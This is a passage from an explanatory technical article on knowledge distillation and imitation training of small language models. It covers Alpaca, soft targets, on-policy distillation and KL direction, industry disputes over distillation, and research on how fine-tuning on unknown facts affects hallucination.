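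Much smaller models can now compete with Alpaca on AlpacaEval. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports a win rate of about 36% on the benchmark's first version for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fourteenth of Alpaca's size. Alpaca's win rate is 26.5%, but the comparison is rough because a different judge can shift a win rate considerably. The Qwen model's rate also fell to about 17% after adjustment for length. On the second version, LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0* lists IBM's Granite 3.3 8B at 62.7%, while Alpaca's length-adjusted rate is 5.9%.

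The change in benchmark scores is just as large. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, Qwen reports 91.1% for its 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B and 88.8% for the 4B model, which is smaller than Alpaca. Most of this progress probably comes from better base models and far more training of every kind, so it isn't evidence against Stanford's recipe. That explanation fits Hashimoto's view that the base model was the bottleneck.

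Small models still make up facts, however. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. It answered 14.7% correctly, and in 82% of the remaining cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

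## How training on a teacher's text differs from classical knowledge distillation

Alpaca learned only from text that text-davinci-003 generated, whereas classical knowledge distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave this older method its standard form, using models that classify images and sounds.

### Soft targets and temperature

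A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, the same setting that controls how random generated text is, and it is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, and Hinton and colleagues call the resulting probabilities soft targets.

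The softening matters because a good classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class, and the tiny probabilities of the other classes also carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A classifier might put the chance that a handwritten 2 is really a 3 at one in a million, and the chance that it is a 7 at one in a billion. At temperature 1, neither probability has much effect on training. At temperature 20, they rise to about 0.50 and 0.35 of the top class's probability, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

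The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(-\log q_y^{(1)}\right)+(1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\right)$$

Here $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, and the superscript for the temperature. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the correct label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues wrote this term as a cross-entropy too, but the two forms differ only by an amount that training can't change. The factor $T^2$ offsets the weaker effect of soft targets at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft targets.

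In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained only on the labels, made 146. With soft targets from the large network, the smaller one made 74. The comparison slightly favors soft targets, since the smaller network had no other protection against overfitting. In a second test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. Once they had corrected its bias against that class, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

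### One word or three probabilities

Suppose the instruction is again to give the opposite of "hot", and the teacher has only three possible answers. It gives "cold" a probability of 0.6, "cool" 0.3 and "warm" 0.1. The student starts by giving each answer a probability of one third.

At temperature 1, a training step pushes each word's logit in proportion to the word's target minus the student's current probability for it. If the program samples one word from the teacher and gets "cold", the target is 1 for "cold" and 0 for every other word. If it uses the teacher's probabilities instead, each word's target is the probability the teacher gave it.

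| Word | Teacher's probability | Push from the single word "cold" | Push from the three probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.6 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| cool | 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| warm | 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

Training on the single word lowers the student's probabilities for "cool" and "warm" equally, although "cool" is nearly right and "warm" is wrong. Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves "cool" almost unchanged. One time in ten, the sampled word will be "warm", which pushes the student towards a wrong answer.

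Over many samples, these errors cancel out. If the program draws "cold" 60% of the time, "cool" 30% and "warm" 10%, the average push equals the one in the last column. Sampled text therefore provides the same information as the probabilities, but only over many samples.

### Distilling whole responses

A language model's output is a sequence of choices, so there are two ways to apply the method. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried both on machine translation. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of a reference translation. In sequence-level distillation, the aim is to match the teacher's probabilities for entire translations:

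$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_{y}p_T(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $p_T$ the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. No program can compute this sum, because it covers every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 words.

Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single translation of each sentence, the best they could find by beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once. They then trained the student on these translations with the ordinary loss. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. It also beat a model trained without distillation by 4.2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when both took the most probable word at each step. The method worked well even though it looks like a crude approximation.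 For German to English, the translation found by the simplest version of the search had only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average.

### Alpaca's loss as an estimate

Kim and Rush also mention the option of sampling from the teacher instead of searching for its best output. This leads directly to Alpaca. For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence from teacher to student splits into two parts:

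$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}=-H(p_T)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first part contains $H(p_T)$, the entropy of the teacher's responses, which depends only on the teacher. Training the student can't change it. The second is the student's average loss on responses sampled from the teacher. With $K$ samples, a program can estimate that average:

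$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(p_T)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log p_\theta(y^{(k)}\mid x)$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each term on the right is the sum of the token losses used in instruction tuning. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the KL divergence from the teacher on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the same result token by token in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*.

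The three-word example shows how the constant works. One student has the teacher's probabilities, and another swaps the probabilities of "cool" and "warm", giving them 0.1 and 0.3. On the single sample "cold", both have a loss of 0.51. Over many samples, the first student's loss averages 0.90, which is the teacher's entropy and the lowest possible average. The second student's loss averages 1.12, and the difference of 0.22 is its KL divergence from the teacher.

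Alpaca used $K = 1$, with one response for each of 52,002 prompts. Text-davinci-003 wrote the prompts as well as the responses, so the average covers the tasks that the teacher tended to propose rather than those that users bring. Many prompts resemble each other, and the student can learn from them together, which partly makes up for having only one sample per prompt. But Stanford passed through the data three times, and repeating a response adds no information about what else the teacher might have written. A student that fitted the data perfectly would give every sampled response a probability of 1, unlike the teacher.

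### When the estimate is off

The derivation assumes that the responses are fair samples from the teacher, which isn't true at temperatures below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the student learns these sharper probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the student sees only "cold". *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes Kim and Rush's method as this limiting case, in which the temperature approaches zero. Self-Instruct's temperature of 0 had the same effect, whereas Alpaca's temperature of 1 fits the derivation.

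Filtering changes the target too. If a program deleted every "warm", the student would learn probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 for the other two words. It would match the teacher less closely but do the task better. Alpaca's filters mostly checked instructions, so they changed the mix of prompts more than the responses.

Alpaca also departs from the derivation because text-davinci-003 wrote its responses in long batches and under a word limit, and neither condition appears in the student's prompt. The student therefore learned how text-davinci-003 answers when writing a dataset, which may differ from how it would have answered a user.

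### What each method requires

| | Classical distillation | Training on a teacher's text, as with Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher provides | Probabilities for every possible token | Text |
| Tokenizer | Normally the same for both models | Can differ |
| Source of prompts | Usually an existing dataset | The teacher, starting from 175 human-written tasks |
| Owner of the teacher | Usually the developer of the student | Another company |
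| Signal per token | A full set of probabilities | One chosen token |

The rows on prompts and ownership describe common practice rather than requirements, but a difference in tokenizers is a technical obstacle. LLaMA's tokenizer splits "85" into two digits. If the teacher's tokenizer treats "85" as one token, the two models make different numbers of predictions for the same text, so their probabilities don't match up one to one. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer splits the text again.

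Probabilities also take up much more space than text. Alpaca's responses contain roughly three million tokens, so storing a two-byte probability for every entry in a 32,000-token vocabulary at each position would take about 190 GB.

Hinton and colleagues argued that training on the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, gives a small model a signal that varies less from one example to the next, so the model can often learn from much less data. If so, these probabilities should help most when examples are scarce.

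### Learning from the student's own text

Both methods, as described so far, train the student on text it did not write. When the student is used, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose Alpaca is calculating the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 and writes the total as 33 instead of 34. The teacher would rarely have made that mistake, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from it, and the next step is likely to be wrong too.

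The problem grows with answer length. If each token had an independent 1% chance of leading the student permanently off course, about 55% of 60-token answers would be unaffected, but only one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be. Real models do better because they sometimes recover. The mismatch probably matters less for Alpaca's short answers than for long reasoning traces.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by having the student write the training text. The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student then writes new answers. With Google's T5 models as students, this method produced 2.1 times as much improvement on summarization as earlier forms of distillation, and 1.9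 times as much on arithmetic.

Developers must also choose the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, the version used so far, averages over the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL averages over the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_i p_{T,i}\log\frac{p_{T,i}}{p_{\theta,i}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)=\sum_i p_{\theta,i}\log\frac{p_{\theta,i}}{p_{T,i}}$$

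The choice matters when a small student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose it can manage only one of two imperfect versions of the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Student's probabilities for "cold", "cool" and "warm" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Forward KL favours the even spread because it heavily penalizes a student that almost never produces a word the teacher sometimes uses. Reverse KL favours the concentrated version because it penalizes a student for often producing "warm", a word the teacher rarely uses. Agarwal and colleagues note that forward KL can lead a small student to produce text to which the teacher assigns low probability, while reverse KL gives less varied answers. They found that the better choice depends on the task.

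Reverse KL is also convenient for on-policy distillation because $\log p_T-\log p_\theta$ can serve as a reward for each token the student writes. Computing this reward requires only that token's probability from the teacher.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Both runs started from the same Qwen3 8B model, already trained on teachers' responses, and used only mathematics and coding prompts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the results were:

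| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' responses only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

This is a large gain for a tenth of the computation, though it requires a stronger teacher. The result doesn't show whether more teacher-written text would have done as well, but Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an estimate. Training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts brought a similar model to 60% on the same test, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

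On-policy distillation needs prompts but no reference answers, and the student can write the prompts itself. In one test in *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model averaged 25.7% on six mathematics benchmarks before distillation. It averaged 41.1% after distillation with prompts it had written without special training, and 43.0% with an existing collection of problems. It averaged 46.2% when the prompts came from a copy of the student that had first been trained to write questions that drew out useful feedback from the teacher.

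Later work has complicated the explanation for these gains. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each student write its answers once, before training, and reused them throughout. This beat standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of models. A 4B Qwen student's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 18.3% to 57.4%, compared with 44.9% for the standard method. The advantage was greatest where student and teacher initially favoured different tokens. As such a student's answers grew longer in training, they drifted away from anything the teacher would write, and the teacher's feedback became less useful. Zhao and colleagues tried teacher-written answers with two of the pairs, and these did worse than the student's original ones. So training on the student's own text seems to help, even when all of it was written before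 training.

The amount of signal per token may also matter less than the theory suggests. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained students on only one or two tokens of each answer, about 0.05% of all tokens. When they picked the tokens on which teacher and student differed most, the results usually matched or beat training on every token. Some of the best students were further from the teacher by reverse KL, so closer imitation of the teacher can't fully explain the results.

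### When probabilities help most

These experiments mostly concern mathematics. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested general instruction following, which is closer to Alpaca's purpose. It used Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,000 instruction-response pairs. The teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, and the students were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Teacher and student first trained on the same examples in the ordinary way. The student then trained further to match the teacher's probabilities, giving equal weight to the dataset's responses and its own.

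The table shows how many points this added to the average score on five benchmarks, compared with ordinary instruction tuning alone:

| Student | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 80,000 | 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 3B | +2.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 8B | +2.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

For the two larger students, training on the teacher's probabilities helped with small datasets and made almost no difference with large ones, as Hinton and colleagues' argument would predict. The 1B model shows no clear trend. Liu, Ma and colleagues mention a gain of up to 5 points at 10,000 examples, but the largest gain in their averages is 2.4 points. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the distilled students had already completed ordinary training before distillation began.

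They also trained the 8B student only on text, with five responses sampled from the teacher for each instruction. This is Alpaca's method with $K=5$. On the full dataset, this student averaged 50.5%, compared with 51.5% for matching probabilities and 51.6% for ordinary instruction tuning on the original responses. With Qwen2.5 models, training on text did slightly better than matching probabilities (49.7% versus 49.2%), and ordinary instruction tuning again did best, at 51.2%.

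Alpaca's 52,000 examples are in the range where the benefit of matching the teacher's probabilities was disappearing, so Stanford may have lost little by training without them. But the comparison is loose because the teacher in that experiment had learned from the same data as its students. With a stronger teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, matching probabilities on the full dataset raised the 8B student's average by about 4 points. Liu, Ma and colleagues did not report a student trained only on that teacher's text, so the gain could come from the better teacher rather than from its probabilities.

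More examples could help a student much more than the teacher's probabilities did. On a set of school science questions with 1,100 training examples, the 1B student scored 26.7% after ordinary training and 38.1% after distillation. Adding 100,000 examples that the 70B model had generated raised the student's score to 70.2%.

### What providers withhold and forbid

A developer who can see only a commercial model's text can't use classical distillation, or on-policy distillation as described here. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for some models, while Anthropic's returned none. Companies also hide the raw reasoning of their reasoning models. When OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

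Providers can't withhold a model's answers, so they use contracts to restrict how those answers are used. OpenAI's ban on using output to develop competing models already applied to Alpaca, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar ban.

These restrictions became a political issue in 2026. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories and of using distillation to train its next models (Taipei Times, 2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for this purpose, according to a Reuters report in The News. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

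On February 23, Anthropic made a broader accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges is about 300 times the number of records in Alpaca's dataset. Anthropic called distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories routinely apply to their own models, but objected that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

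Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the House committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of distillation on an industrial scale. Kratsios warned that the resulting products could appear to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

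The accusers have a commercial or political interest in the matter, and only the companies can see the usage records behind their claims. Even if the figures are right, they measure how much text the laboratories collected, not how much a model gains from such text.

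## What imitation adds to a small model and what it leaves out

In early 2023, several teams followed Alpaca by training small models on ChatGPT's answers. One team claimed that its model, Vicuna, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own models on ChatGPT's answers to check such claims. Crowd workers rated these models highly, but the models' scores on tests of knowledge and coding did not improve.

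### The False Promise experiments

The team at the University of California, Berkeley, started with three base models: OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA 7B and 13B. For this dataset, it collected ChatGPT's text from public sources without querying the model. The text included about 50,000 conversations users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The team trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material. The largest amount is about 50 times as much text as Alpaca's responses contain.

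About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three workers judged each pair, with ties allowed. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Because this figure counts every tie in the student's favour, a perfect copy of ChatGPT would score above 50%, and a model with 70% may still lose more comparisons than it wins. The team also left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, although bad code is one of the easiest failures to prove.

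Adding training data soon stopped improving the ratings, but increasing the size of the base model kept improving them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern.

Student models trained on the mixed ChatGPT data did no better than their base models on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions about subjects that Wikipedia covers. On some of these benchmarks, they did worse.

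### A close copy of the style

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely a LLaMA student copied ChatGPT's writing style. They asked ChatGPT each question twice and used the similarity between its two answers as a rough ceiling.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
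| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the student model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT, and most of the change in style came from the first 20 million tokens. But training on the same kind of data lowered LLaMA 7B's score on Natural Questions from 17 to 10, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

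For example, when asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the student model both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the student's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker would need to know the subject to notice.

The style that students copied included refusals, which had some value. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language, the students' output became less toxic as they trained on more data, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, found a similar effect on another test. LLaMA 7B produced toxic text in 85.4% of cases, a version trained on ShareGPT conversations in 5.5%, and ChatGPT in 27.7%. These rates suggest that the students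 may have learned to refuse without learning when ChatGPT would.

### Broad and local imitation

The ShareGPT experiments used broad imitation, which tries to copy everything a teacher model does. To test local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones, showing it five examples at a time.

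| Training data | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad: mixed ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Local: 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

Local imitation closed about a third of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT's score of 31, and almost two thirds of the 13B model's gap. Broad imitation used far more data and made both models worse.

The 6,000 short pairs probably did not contain many of the facts in the test. More plausibly, they taught the student to answer briefly from what LLaMA had already learned. An answer counts only if it matches the reference, so a chatty sentence may get no credit even if it contains the right name. Solved examples in the prompt would make short answers more likely, but the paper gives their number as three in one place and zero in another. The fall from 17 to 10 may therefore partly reflect a change in the form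 of the answers rather than a loss of facts.

### The argument that fine-tuning extracts knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues explain their results with an argument they credit to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others. The argument is that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express what it knows, and that fine-tuning on facts it lacks teaches it to guess.

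If this is right, training on a better teacher's answers can harm a small model. Suppose the small model has never learned when Dodoma became the capital of Tanzania, and the teacher's answer gives the year as 1974. The small model could learn the date, but it could also learn to answer such questions with a confident year even when it doesn't know the right one.

The evidence for the first premise is good. In the Berkeley experiments, larger base models scored higher on every benchmark, and more imitation data did not help. Wang, Ivison and colleagues report a cleaner comparison, in which model size and instruction data are almost constant. After training on the same mixture, LLaMA 7B solved 25% of the GSM8K math problems, and its successor LLaMA 2 7B, which was pre-trained on twice as much text, solved 37%. On MMLU, they scored 44.8% and 49.2%.

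Synthetic text can also teach facts if there is enough of it. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite documents as paraphrases, quizzes and other kinds of training text. Its largest run used a trillion tokens of synthetic text based on Wikipedia, about as much text as Meta used to pre-train LLaMA 7B. This fits the Berkeley team's view that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset closer to the scale of pre-training, although it doesn't show that a smaller amount would have failed.

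The second premise matters only if a model has stored facts that it fails to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in its test but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11% or 12%. In smaller models, a larger share of errors comes from facts the model never stored, so fine-tuning has less to extract.

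*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to answer questions while learning almost no new facts. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, but updated only its attention layers, which move information between tokens. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 94.6% of the training questions about known facts and only 1% of those about unknown facts.

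### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

The third premise was a conjecture in 2023. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of solved examples and some randomness in the answers. If it never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on separate questions.

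| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy at the best point in training | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and at that point removing the unknown examples from a mixed dataset made almost no difference. The damage came later. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy over the course of training:

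$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. With a dataset that is half unknown, learning all of the unknown facts costs about four points, which is close to the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% in the table. The copy trained only on unknown facts suffered most. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S had reliably known the answers to some of the test questions. After 50 epochs, this copy got only 55.8% of those right.

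A copy trained only on the facts that the model already answered most reliably scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for a copy trained on facts that the model sometimes got right. Gekhman and colleagues see this as evidence against a strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning teaches little more than style.

These results show that unknown facts can do harm, but they don't show that the model has learned to guess. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly with LLaMA 2 7B. In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the training answers to unfamiliar ones were all B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model moved towards an even split between B and C.

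In another experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The student then said this more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead gave that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the student said it regardless of how familiar a question was. This is strong evidence that a model learns from its unfamiliar examples what to do when it lacks an answer, so a teacher that always answers would teach it to guess.

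But guessing doesn't easily explain why a model forgets facts it had already learned. Kaplan and colleagues trained models to place invented towns in real countries. Some towns had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. The models learned both kinds perfectly, and both should encourage guessing equally. With a million new facts, however, the realistic names lowered accuracy on previously learned facts by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part realistic and part code had an effect in between. The likely cause is interference. A model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

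The two explanations can both be right, because the experiments measured different errors. Kang and colleagues studied questions that the model could never answer well, while Kaplan and colleagues studied questions that it had answered correctly before. The original argument explains the first kind of error well but doesn't cover the second.

Short training may not avoid the harm either. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Qwen model trained for three epochs, as Alpaca was, on facts about invented people, some of whom it already knew from earlier training. When all the examples of one kind of fact, such as university majors, were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that kind of fact about people it did know fell by more than half. Keeping some known people among the examples slowed the decline, and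 so did adding a few at the end of training. A dataset may therefore do more damage if its unknown facts make up a whole subject than if the same number are scattered among facts the student already knows.

### Unknown facts in ordinary instruction data

All of these experiments used short questions, and their training data contained far more unknown facts than a typical instruction dataset. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on related facts. Its accuracy was 82.0% before training, rose at first, and ended at 79.5%. When they updated only the attention layers, accuracy ended at 86.0%, but the model improved less at following instructions. So Alpaca's data had the predicted effect, but the net loss was only 2.5 points.

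Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied longer answers. They split human-written responses into individual claims and checked which of them Qwen3 4B, a base model from 2025, could consistently recall. It failed on about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, varying the share of known claims in the responses, and had each write biographies of 500 people:

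| Known claims in training | Claims that were correct | Number of correct claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three versions were trained on 302 example refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. It was trained to state only facts the model had already learned, so it could learn to refuse when it lacked the knowledge to answer. The other two were also trained to state facts they hadn't learned. This fits well with the findings on "I don't know" answers.

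The version with only known claims made fewer errors mainly because it made fewer claims overall. It also gave far fewer correct claims than the version with half, so which is better depends on how harmful a wrong claim is. Oddly, 50% and 0% produced almost the same accuracy, although the guessing argument would imply a steady decline. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison with only one model and one dataset, and an automatic checker judged the claims.

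Becker and colleagues also trained the base model on its own answers, a simpler way to avoid training it on facts it doesn't know. This did not reduce errors, presumably because the model's answers already contained mistakes.

Copying a stronger model's style can also lead a student to go beyond what it knows. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) show LLaMA 2 students that start with a correct answer and then invent details to match the length and depth of the answers in their training data. Students trained on simplified versions of the same answers gave shorter answers and invented less.

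### Which conclusions have held

Gudibande and colleagues name three weaknesses that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT's training data may have included the benchmark questions, the researchers collected their own data in simple ways, and they used only supervised learning. It also matters that they trained the student models for only one epoch and that the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

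The possible leak of test questions is the least important because it could exaggerate ChatGPT's lead but could not explain why the student models failed to improve on their base models.

The choice of data turned out to matter a great deal. Wang, Ivison and colleagues replied within weeks, with LLaMA 13B students tested on a wider set of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | LLaMA 13B | Trained on Alpaca's data | Trained on ShareGPT | ChatGPT |
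|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 | 88.4 |
| TyDiQA, questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 51.9 |

Here broad imitation did raise some scores, even though both teams used ShareGPT conversations and LLaMA 13B. The gain on MMLU may come partly from how the models were tested. They saw no solved examples, whereas the Berkeley team gave five, so the base model had to work out the expected form of answer by itself. A lack of examples can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where every model saw eight worked solutions and the score nearly doubled. "Little to none" was therefore too strong a summary, although training on ShareGPT closed only a fifth of the gap to ChatGPT on GSM8K and a tenth on HumanEval.

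The same comparison supports local imitation. Training on about 20,000 coding examples written by text-davinci-003 brought the HumanEval score to 34.2, as high as training on the much larger ShareGPT collection. Alpaca's data lowered the GSM8K score, probably because its short answers contain little step-by-step working.

Training for only one epoch probably limited how many facts the students learned, since models are slow to learn facts they don't already know. More epochs would have taught them some more facts, but would have risked the damage that later experiments found.

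Using only supervised learning was a more serious restriction, since reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both improved Qwen3 8B after it had trained on its teachers' responses. In a small coding test in *Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026), a 7B Qwen coding model solved 76.7% of 150 problems before imitation, and between 69.3% and 74.0% after imitating correct solutions by one of three frontier models. On 68 harder problems, imitating all three models reduced the number it solved from four to two, while reinforcement learning on the teachers' problems raised it to five or six. Differences of one or two problems could easily be chance, so this test adds little to the Qwen3 result.

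The Berkeley team's conclusion about factual knowledge has held up best. Small models are much stronger now, but Qwen3.5 9B still got most of Artificial Analysis's factual questions wrong. The team's conclusion about skills now applies less widely, especially in mathematics, where student models trained on a teacher's written reasoning have since made large gains.

The team expected companies with a much stronger base model to keep their lead, and companies that only add private fine-tuning data to a widely available model to be easy to imitate. The first prediction is safer when the lead is in broad knowledge than when it is in a skill that a teacher model can write out step by step.

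## Experiments in which fewer, better examples won

The Berkeley models soon stopped improving as the team trained them on more of ChatGPT's text. Three other experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested the effect of better examples, and people often cite them as evidence that data quality matters more than dataset size.

### Self-Instruct with more examples and with better responses

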